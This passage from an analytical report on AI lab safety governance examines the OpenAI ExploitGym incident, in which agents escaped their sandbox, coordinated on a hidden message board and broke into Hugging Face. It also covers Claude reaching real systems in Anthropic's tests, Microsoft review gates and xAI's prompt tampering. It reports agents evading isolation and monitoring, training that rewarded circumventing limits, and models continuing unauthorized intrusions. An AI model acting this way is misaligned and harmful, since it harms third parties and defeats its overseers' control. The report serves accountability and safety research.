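| Late May | An agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | An unnamed internal team | OpenAI doesn't say | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call response staff | Let the evaluation continue | The same leaders |
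| July 5 | An outage of the shared service, with signs that someone had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the service offline, closed the known route and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 | The leaders, who did not know about the message board |
| July 11–13 | The break-in at Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | None | The whole company |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether the break-in had affected its own data | The whole company, which did not know its agents were responsible |
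| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Security responders | Investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs | The responders, who had no evidence yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | Responders at both companies | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym entirely | Nobody directly involved |

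OpenAI does not say whom the internal team told in late May, or whether the on-call staff knew about that sighting a month later. The June 27 decision appears only in the technical report; the blog post's 16-entry timeline omits it. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have," which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

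An outside review did not settle these points. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, an AI evaluation organization, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on the agents' behavior between July 7 and 13. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or the earlier incidents in training. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the new details scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying.

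The organizational timeline therefore comes mainly from what OpenAI chose to publish when it had legal reasons to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents, which could show who received which message.

### The restart on July 7

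The best evidence of divided knowledge concerns the decision to resume testing. On-call staff had identified the agents' message board on June 27. Eight days later, OpenAI says, neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. They made the repairs one would expect if a single piece of software had been compromised, closing the route they had found. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but the agents had made a new one by July 8.

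Somebody at OpenAI had relevant knowledge at the time, and the leaders apparently did not. It is less certain that this was because nobody told them. OpenAI's wording fits two explanations. The leaders may never have heard about the message board, which would be fragmentation, or they may have had a note about it and not understood what it meant.

The knowledge also might not have changed their decision. It should have made a difference, because engineers can fix a flaw in one program, but agents that look for ways to cooperate will probably look again after the fix. A leader who understood this might have cut the tests off from the shared service altogether, as OpenAI did on July 20, and that option was presumably available two weeks earlier. But by July 20 OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked another company, which is a much stronger reason to act than an unexplained message board.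 And the on-call staff who knew about the board on June 27 had let the test run.

### The June 27 decision

Missing information is a weaker explanation for what happened on June 27. The responders investigated the alert and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes no employee's reasoning, which would be most useful for understanding this decision.

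The alert may have looked normal. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so the people on call may have been used to alarms from it. They may also have assumed that the sandbox would hold, because nobody had told them that agents had already reached the internet in May. In that case, a lack of information would have contributed to what looks like poor judgment.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose agents have an escape route to the outside world in one hacking test out of 20, and that an alert like this one occurs in 80 percent of those tests and 20 percent of the others. The alert then raises the chance of an escape route from 5 percent to about 17 percent. Suppose the on-call engineer also has a report of forbidden internet access from a month earlier, and that such a report is ten times as likely if an escape route exists. The report raises the chance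 to about 68 percent. An engineer who stops tests at 25 percent, the break-even point for the furniture company's chatbot, would let this test continue after seeing only the alert but would stop it after seeing both the alert and the report.

The calculation is generous to the on-call staff because it assumes they had only an ambiguous alert. They had also confirmed that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating, which broke the test's rules whether or not the agents could get out. Stopping one evaluation for a day to investigate would probably have been a minor disruption compared with the possible harm.

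Pressure from executives may have discouraged people from stopping. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a version of a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no further security measures followed. The Times had seen the messages.

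If this account is right, the warning reached OpenAI's senior leaders and they did not act on it, which is a problem of priorities rather than fragmentation. A Chinese summary of the same story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that, according to employees, OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Authority over security in general may therefore have been fairly concentrated, even if nobody clearly had authority over this kind of incident. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

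Later reporting supports the same reading, though less directly. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), published in November, cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their main fear was that outsiders could steal OpenAI's technology, not that agents could get out, so the story is better evidence about the company's priorities than about this incident.

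### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. The earliest dated from April.

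All three occurred in test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run such evaluations. Claude was told to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was also told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection until the review.

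This gap was between two companies, so it falls outside this report's definition of organizational fragmentation. It may not be a case of divided knowledge either, because if neither company knew that the machines were online, neither could have warned the other. "Misunderstanding" suggests that they had different ideas of how the environment should work, perhaps with each assuming that the other had tested the connection, but Anthropic does not explain further. Either way, apparently nobody did the necessary check for internet access before the tests began.

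The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts since April, but casual reading would probably have missed it. Only six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one. Staff would have had to read roughly 15,000 for an even chance. Runs in which Claude reached the internet without doing damage would improve these odds, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. Testing the connection would have been much easier, and Anthropic lists it among several measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with monitoring the logs in real time.

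Anthropic acted quickly once it began the review on July 23. That day, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's on-call staff had firmer evidence on June 27 but did not stop any evaluations. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, however, because Anthropic's staff had read about the Hugging Face break-in two days before the review, while OpenAI's staff had no such example to learn from.

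A later search turned up a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious. The same partner built the evaluations behind all four incidents. This points to a fault in the arrangement with that partner rather than in Anthropic's testing generally, unless the partner also built most of the tests in which such an incident could happen.

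### Isolation, safeguards and model behavior

Weak isolation helps explain both companies' incidents. At Anthropic, the internet connection was open. At OpenAI, the agents got out through previously unknown security flaws, and after the company closed one route and resumed testing, they were back on the internet in about a day. OpenAI's teams could not have warned each other about a flaw that nobody had discovered, but the company knew from late May that its isolation could fail.

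Both companies had also deliberately turned off safeguards that they apply to released models, because a test of a model's abilities is less informative if a filter blocks the attempt. OpenAI estimates that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs them with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

The purpose of the test does not explain why OpenAI was not watching more closely, since a monitor that only reads would not have spoiled the results. Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' step-by-step reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers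 running the evaluation, and that the company did not know about the break-in for a week. OpenAI applied a stricter rule to coding agents than to the agents it was testing for hacking, which had fewer safeguards. That looks like fragmented standards, although the emails to executives suggest that at least some people knew about the weakness and chose not to fix it.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is useful, but employees had warned the company in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and in June, two weeks before it. The estimate may also be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

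The models' behavior was plainly a cause too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and agents kept working on them instead of giving up. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR counted roughly 1,200 on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Some agents saw what the others were doing and declined to take part.

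But the models' behavior and the missed warnings are linked. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was in training during May and June, when agents could already use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment, and that this behavior became more common over the course of one training run. If the team that saw an agent on the board in late May had been able to get training paused, the model might have had fewer weeks to learn this behavior. OpenAI has not tested this, and the training would still have had other flaws.

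Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that everything it encountered was part of a simulation. This is a reasonable account of much of what happened, but Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from that conclusion. In four of the six runs, an older model recognized that it had reached a real company's systems and continued, but a newer model stopped when it realized this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Claude internet access for a test, and Claude took a series of unauthorized actions online. Such behavior can therefore occur without a misunderstanding about internet access.

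Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Several labs had the same kind of incident within a few months, though they presumably do not all divide up their work in the same way. This suggests that the incidents began because the labs were all testing much more capable models in environments that were not secure enough to contain them. How each company was organized is more relevant to how long the incidents lasted.

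### What one incident owner could have changed

Suppose that from late May one person at OpenAI had been responsible for any case of agents breaking out of their tests, received every report of it, and held the authority to stop the tests and decide when they could restart.

This owner would have made the biggest difference on July 7. She would have known about the message board and the earlier internet access, and so had reason to ask whether the repairs dealt with either. Keeping the tests off for another week would have prevented the break-in for at least that week. She might also have acted in late May, when the sighting apparently led to no decision that reached the incident leaders. On June 27 she would have had two reports to consider, while the on-call staff may have had only one. She could still have made the same choice they did, particularly if she knew that executives wanted the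 tests finished.

She could have done little between July 8 and July 13, because nobody at OpenAI was alerted to what was happening. She might have responded faster after July 16, when Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask about its own data, and nobody seems to have considered that the attacker might be one of OpenAI's models. Someone who had spent seven weeks following agents that reached the internet might have considered it. By then the damage to Hugging Face was done, but two days' warning might have prevented what happened on July 19, when the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios.

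At Anthropic, it would have helped to have someone responsible for the connection between the two companies' systems. That person's main job would have been to test, before each evaluation, whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic now says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to stop each company from relying on the other.

An owner could not have found the unknown software flaws or corrected the training that rewarded agents for evading limits. She could have overruled executives who thought monitoring was less urgent than a release date only if they had given her that power in advance.

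OpenAI's planned changes address several of these problems. The company says it will define which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts from its new monitors, which read models' reasoning, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI describes this rule only for those monitors, and the June 27 alert came from a network monitoring tool. A similar rule for that tool would have required a pause, since the responders had confirmed that the alert was real. It would have applied whether their mistake came from missing information or from poor judgment, which makes it a better remedy than a new channel between teams.

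The plan also lists several teams that must take part in a response, including safety and security, but does not specify that one person will be in charge. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response before the break-in.

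## Can a central review board stop a release?

OpenAI's planned changes include deciding who may approve the restart of a test. Microsoft requires a similar approval before it releases an AI product. Such an approval is a review gate, a check that a system must pass before release or use. A board that runs a review gate can stop a release if the team brings the project to the board, or if the team has no way to publish without the board's approval. In the two Microsoft releases that reportedly missed review, the teams seem not to have brought their projects to the board, and they seem to have had a way to publish without its approval.

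### Rules and locks

A review needs a trigger, such as a new model or a sensitive use. The team that wants the release then submits evidence, usually test results and a description of its safeguards, and someone with authority over the release approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. Something also has to hold the product back until that decision, such as a written rule or a technical control.

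Suppose the pump company sets up a board to approve AI agents. A written rule could require the hiring department's manager to send the board a form before switching on an agent, but a manager who forgets or has never heard of the rule can still switch it on. The company could instead use a technical control, setting its login system to give an agent an account only after the board has recorded its approval. A manager who forgot the form would then get an error message, and the agent couldn't open the shared drive.

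A lab could do the same for a model. The board would approve a particular set of files, and only an automated release system would have the password to the lab's public account. If someone altered the files after the review, the system would not publish them.

This lock would not stop a researcher from uploading the model through a personal account. Staff also need a way to override a lock in an emergency, and they may come to use it when there is no emergency, as Snook's theory of practical drift would predict. And because a lock checks only for the board's approval, it would not stop a release that the board approved by mistake.

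### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI leads the writing of the company's AI policies and runs some of its reviews. Each division has its own responsible-AI leads and "champions", who help product teams follow the policies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* and *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describe three kinds of review.

| | Generative AI review | Sensitive Uses review | Frontier model review |
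|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new generative AI product or feature | A use that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights | Early tests that show frontier capabilities |
| Evidence | Answers to a short questionnaire, then whatever tests and documents the answers call for | Risk tests designed with the reviewers | Capability ratings before and after safeguards |
| Who decides | Central experts give guidance and requirements | The Sensitive Uses team sets requirements | Executive Officers or their delegates |
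| Cases, July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 | More than 450 | Not given |

A Microsoft project needs a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets health care first would qualify. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for office workers, also qualified. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that the requirements for these projects often go beyond the company's general standard.

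Microsoft's frontier review starts during a model's training, with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment of whether it could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. If the risk is rated high or critical, staff must add safeguards until the rating falls to medium or low. They then send the executives a recommendation arguing that they have reduced the risk enough, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards allow a secure release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

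The framework makes clear who has the final say, but describes no technical lock to enforce the decision. Microsoft has some of the parts for one. In 2024 it introduced a central tool for review paperwork, with a dashboard that shows which teams have completed their requirements. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) adds that the company separates its development systems from those that serve customers, and uses "just-in-time" access, which generally means granting permissions only when someone needs them. But Microsoft does not say that a team needs a completed AI review to get this access, so a release could go ahead even if the dashboard showed that its review was missing.

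Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that it and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds above which the board would review a model before its first release or later deployment. Staff prepared files on the model's risks and tests, and Microsoft separately reviewed the product built on the model. The board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. The 2026 report's section on release decisions doesn't mention the board, so its present role is unclear.

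### The Bing test in India

Microsoft had not finished a mandatory safety review when it made an early version of ChatGPT available in India, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*. The passage comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, identifies the model as GPT-4, which Microsoft tested through Bing in 2022. It says that the test bypassed the joint board and that Microsoft went ahead although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

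Microsoft's 2023 description of the board does not mention the test. Both accounts could be true, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its official release and still have missed the earlier test. That would be a serious gap in the review process, since people in India were already using the product.

The test did produce warnings. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that users ran into problems in November 2022 like those that made news after the chatbot's wider launch the following February. After that launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns. A review of the November complaints might have led to that limit before the launch, though we can't tell whether the board would have asked for it.

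Fragmentation inside one company explains only part of this. If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft went ahead despite the warning. OpenAI evidently couldn't prevent the test, and a joint board can enforce its decisions only if neither company can deploy a model alone. Altman also didn't mention "the breach" to OpenAI's own directors in hours of briefing. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it from an employee after a board meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

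### WizardLM-2

The second case looks more like an accident. In April 2024 a Microsoft Research Asia team in China published the language model WizardLM-2, then removed it within hours. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority (2024), the team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output.

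Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) carries a press report in which an employee says every model needed approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board before publication. The employee seems to mean an internal Microsoft board that covered all the company's models, which may not be the joint board with OpenAI.

If the apology is accurate, this is a fairly clear fragmentation failure. The company had the rule, but the team did not know the process well enough to follow it. A checklist or a reminder would probably have prevented the omission. A technical block on publication would have been more reliable, because it would have worked even if the team had never heard of the board. The researchers had an incentive to call the omission accidental, but their prompt withdrawal of the model is consistent with that explanation.

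Withdrawing the model did not undo the release. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model, and that copies were soon all over the internet. A late review may still limit the harm from a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers, because the company can switch it off, but the company can't get a model's files back after publishing them. A company that can build only one technical lock should probably put it on the publication of model files.

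### xAI's prompt change

Release review also has to cover changes made after release, including those to a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and said someone had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes.

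The company therefore had a review process, but it did not stop the person who changed the prompt. The review was either only a rule or a technical control that somebody could get around. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI promised further checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Newsday found instructions there the same day.

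The promised checks, if xAI built them as described, would be a technical control. Publishing the prompts is weaker, because it lets outsiders notice a bad instruction but doesn't prevent one. It also depends on the published text matching what Grok receives.

The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had blamed an unauthorized prompt change for another incident that February. A second bypass within about three months suggests that the company had not fixed the weakness that allowed the first. The Decoder also reports that Grok's responses cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 change was responsible.

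In July, after Grok had produced antisemitic statements, members of Congress asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place and whether it had followed its usual process for the May update (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The letter shows that the checks were still not publicly documented two months later, but not that they were missing. They could also have worked as intended in July, since a lock against unapproved changes does not stop the company from approving a harmful one.

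### The case against gates

Reviewers can fall behind. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year, or about 48 a week, compared with a little over 1,300 cases in the whole of 2024. If its reviewers could finish only 45 a week, 156 projects would be waiting after a year, and a new one would have to wait about three and a half weeks. Long waits encourage people to skip review, and many companies in EY's September 2026 poll had done so to deploy AI faster.

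Microsoft tries to save reviewers' time by asking teams a few factual questions and assigning each project requirements that match its risk. This is sensible, but it gives teams some control over how much scrutiny they face. A team might describe a launch as a test, or a new system as an update to an old one. Teams may also be tempted to stay just below numerical thresholds. For example, Microsoft runs its early frontier tests on a model that it has fine-tuned (trained further) with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. A team that stopped at 30 percent would avoid that trigger, although its model might meet another one and would still fall under the company's general AI rules.

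None of the reported cases shows a team doing this deliberately. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on how teams classify their projects. It could also look for an unusual number of projects just below each threshold, which would suggest that teams were designing projects to avoid review.

Reviews can also become superficial when executives have already chosen the launch date. Sun Journal reports that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a party for the model. In theory the safety staff could still have found a reason to delay, but they would have had to cancel a launch their leaders were about to celebrate.

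Some people in the industry doubt the value of long reviews before release. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued in February 2023 that a company can't perfect a product in a lab and has to test it with people. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this approach the opposite of caution. Mehdi had a point, because Bing's chatbot went wrong mainly in long conversations, which testers may not have tried often enough. But Microsoft had tested it with people in India three months earlier and apparently learned too little from their complaints. Public testing works as a safety measure only if someone reads the results and can delay the next stage.

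Requiring approval before each stage of a release would combine the two approaches. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to a limited program in March 2026 and to customers generally in June. A phased release like this exposes fewer people to a fault if the company reviews the first stage as a release.

### The releases nobody hears about

Public cases make boards look weaker than they may be. Suppose one company's board reviews 2,000 releases and stops 40 doubtful ones, while another company's board approves all 2,000. At each company, two more releases bypass the board and end up in the news. Outsiders would see two failures at each company but not the 40 releases the first board stopped.

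Companies have little reason to announce that they nearly released something dangerous. In a rare disclosure, Microsoft has claimed that it declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update. But Microsoft's 2026 figures count the cases its reviewers received, not the cases they refused or delayed.

The evidence is better that checks before release change products. While testing an image generator called MAI-Image-1, Microsoft's staff found that a request for people on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, even though nobody had asked for children. They made the safety filter stricter, although it would then block some harmless images. Testers also found that Phi-4, a small model that can process speech, inferred sensitive traits such as a speaker's personality or origin in 27 percent of test prompts. Adding an instruction cut this to 0.4 percent.

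Microsoft chose these examples, and in both the developers could fix the problem without cancelling the release. The examples do not show what would happen if a board refused a finished product that executives wanted to sell. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many releases the board had refused, how many of those refusals executives had overruled, and how many products had been released without approval. Microsoft could estimate the last figure by comparing the products it has released with its record of completed reviews.

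## Should safety staff sit in one team or inside research teams?

A review board like Microsoft's depends on the staff who test a model and write up the results, so it matters where those people work and who manages them. OpenAI is the best-documented case because it has rearranged its safety staff several times since 2024. However, much of what outsiders know comes from leaked memos and former employees.

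### OpenAI's reorganizations since 2024

In 2023 OpenAI described three safety teams to the UK's AI Safety Summit. Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely. Superalignment studied how to ensure that a future AI far more capable than people would still act as people intend. The new Preparedness team would assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

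OpenAI's Superalignment team ended in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI as capable as people, ended that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage said some of the work would pass to the company's new chief economist but did not say where the rest of the staff would go, Fortune (2024) noted.

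OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist." The Next Web and Gizmodo describe the team as Superalignment's successor, but according to Platformer its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Closing it may therefore have had little effect on technical safety work.

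In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one person, Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement, reporting to Glaese. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

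### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which is based on that report, adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

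OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report on August 18, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety."

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The Next Web points out that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams were assigned risk areas, and those people could still report to Jain. If both accounts are right, the work continues under a common manager, but OpenAI no longer has a manager whose only job is catastrophic risk. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but the company did not say in its August reply whether anyone still held that post.

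The work did continue. In early August, OpenAI slowed development of its next model, Astra, because preliminary evidence suggested that it might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI confirmed that rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* on September 1. In its policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, the company had promised an update before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the policy on August 18, two weeks before it confirmed the rating.

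### Arguments for embedding safety staff

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Earlier involvement is probably the best argument for embedding safety staff in the teams that build the models.

Suppose a lab trains a model for ten weeks and then gives a separate safety team two weeks to test it. The team finds that the model has learned to hide mistakes in its code, because training rewarded it for passing tests. Fixing this means repeating six weeks of training, and executives may refuse to delay the launch that long. A safety researcher who worked with the training team might have noticed the problem in week five, when fixing it would have taken one week.

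Faster releases strengthen the argument. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, Chen wrote that shorter release cycles had left OpenAI with "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. A two-week check at the end is a sixth of a 12-week cycle but a third of a six-week one, so the pressure to shorten the check grows.

Embedded staff also know more about the system. They can learn which results look odd to the people who trained the model and which planned tests would fail to measure what they are meant to. A separate team may have to rely on written summaries that leave out detail, as Vaughan described at NASA. The Next Web argues that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and nobody acts on them.

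### Arguments for a separate team

The researcher who noticed the fault in week five might not have reported it. If the head of the training team sets her bonus and has promised executives a launch date, the researcher has a reason to call the fault minor. Even without pressure, she may come to see it as minor after months with colleagues who do. On a separate safety team, her manager would lose less from a delay.

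A separate team can also compare risks that specialists see one at a time. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a model can sometimes break out of a poorly protected test machine, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can set up training runs without help. Each result falls below the threshold for its own category. A model that can do both is more worrying than either result alone, but only someone who reads both reports would notice. At OpenAI, Jain could do this if running the rest of safety leaves enough time.

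Outsiders benefit from knowing whom to ask about safety decisions. OpenAI's 2023 framework had the Preparedness team run evaluations and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from several departments. The team supplied evidence for the decision when a model reached a critical threshold, but did not make it. The Next Web therefore overstates the team's role when it argues that, under the old structure, a named team "owned that call" and so regulators, reporters and employees could hold it to account.

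### Four choices inside one argument

Debates about separate versus embedded teams often combine several questions: where safety staff work from day to day, whom they report to, who can block a release, and who can speak to the board or to outside evaluators. A company can combine the answers in many ways. For example, a bank can put a risk officer on the trading floor, have her report to the chief risk officer, and let her call the board's risk committee without asking the traders or her own manager.

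Where safety staff work mostly affects what they find out and how early, while their reporting line affects what they risk by telling someone, because a manager can usually influence their pay, promotion and next assignment. OpenAI says its risk leads report to Jain, who reported to Glaese when the July changes took effect. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, says Glaese reports to Chen. If so, a warning sent up the normal chain has to pass two people who are also responsible for research before it reaches the chief executive.

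The July changes did not obviously affect who can block a release. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and decides whether to release the model. Management can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster." Only the board can overrule management, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

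Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, adds that the committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company and can require the company to reduce risks. But under the framework, the committee requests its reports and information from management, whose decisions it reviews. If it hears only from management, it might never learn that a safety researcher wanted to delay a launch.

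OpenAI's employees can also report suspected violations of the framework and, within limits, request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI brings in outside experts when it decides that a model needs deeper testing, or when the advisory group wants another opinion. The framework does not give individual researchers the right to call them in.

A researcher who works inside a training team but can go straight to the board committee may be more independent than one in a separate team who can raise concerns only through the chief research officer. The best arrangement is probably a mixture, in which safety staff work beside the people training the models, report to someone whose success doesn't depend on launch dates, and can raise concerns over that person's head without being punished. No lab has published evidence that this works better than the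 alternatives.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large labs have made different choices. The entries for these three companies are based on policies and announcements from 2023 to 2025, and their arrangements may have changed since.

| | Where safety staff work | Who leads or reports | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk leads in existing teams, according to the Financial Times | Risk leads report to the head of safety | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
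| Anthropic | Dedicated safety research teams | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the safety policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Dedicated safety research teams | A co-founder, Shane Legg, leads the AGI Safety Council | Company councils approve the response to serious risks |
| Meta | Most of its Responsible AI team moved to generative AI products in 2023 | The 2025 framework gives no reporting line | Senior decision-makers, whom the framework does not name |

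Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to giving a safety official a formal say. It required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together, and to share any decision to release with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. Staff could report violations to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. Anthropic had given the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, in 2024. Kaplan had the technical knowledge and seniority to be heard, but he also had a stake in the research under review. Critics raise much the same objection to OpenAI's structure.

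Google DeepMind's councils spread the decision across more people, which makes it harder for one executive to approve a model without scrutiny, but an outsider cannot easily tell which member would have to refuse approval. Meta's framework is the least specific of the four about who has the power to decide.

All four companies let METR, the evaluator that also examined the Hugging Face incident, test their internal models for its Frontier Risk Report in 2026. METR could read the models' step-by-step reasoning and review evidence that was not public. Each company could approve which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. METR also published reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk in October 2025 and March 2026. A company that grants such access may still restrict what its employees can tell the evaluator.

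### The dispute over contact with METR

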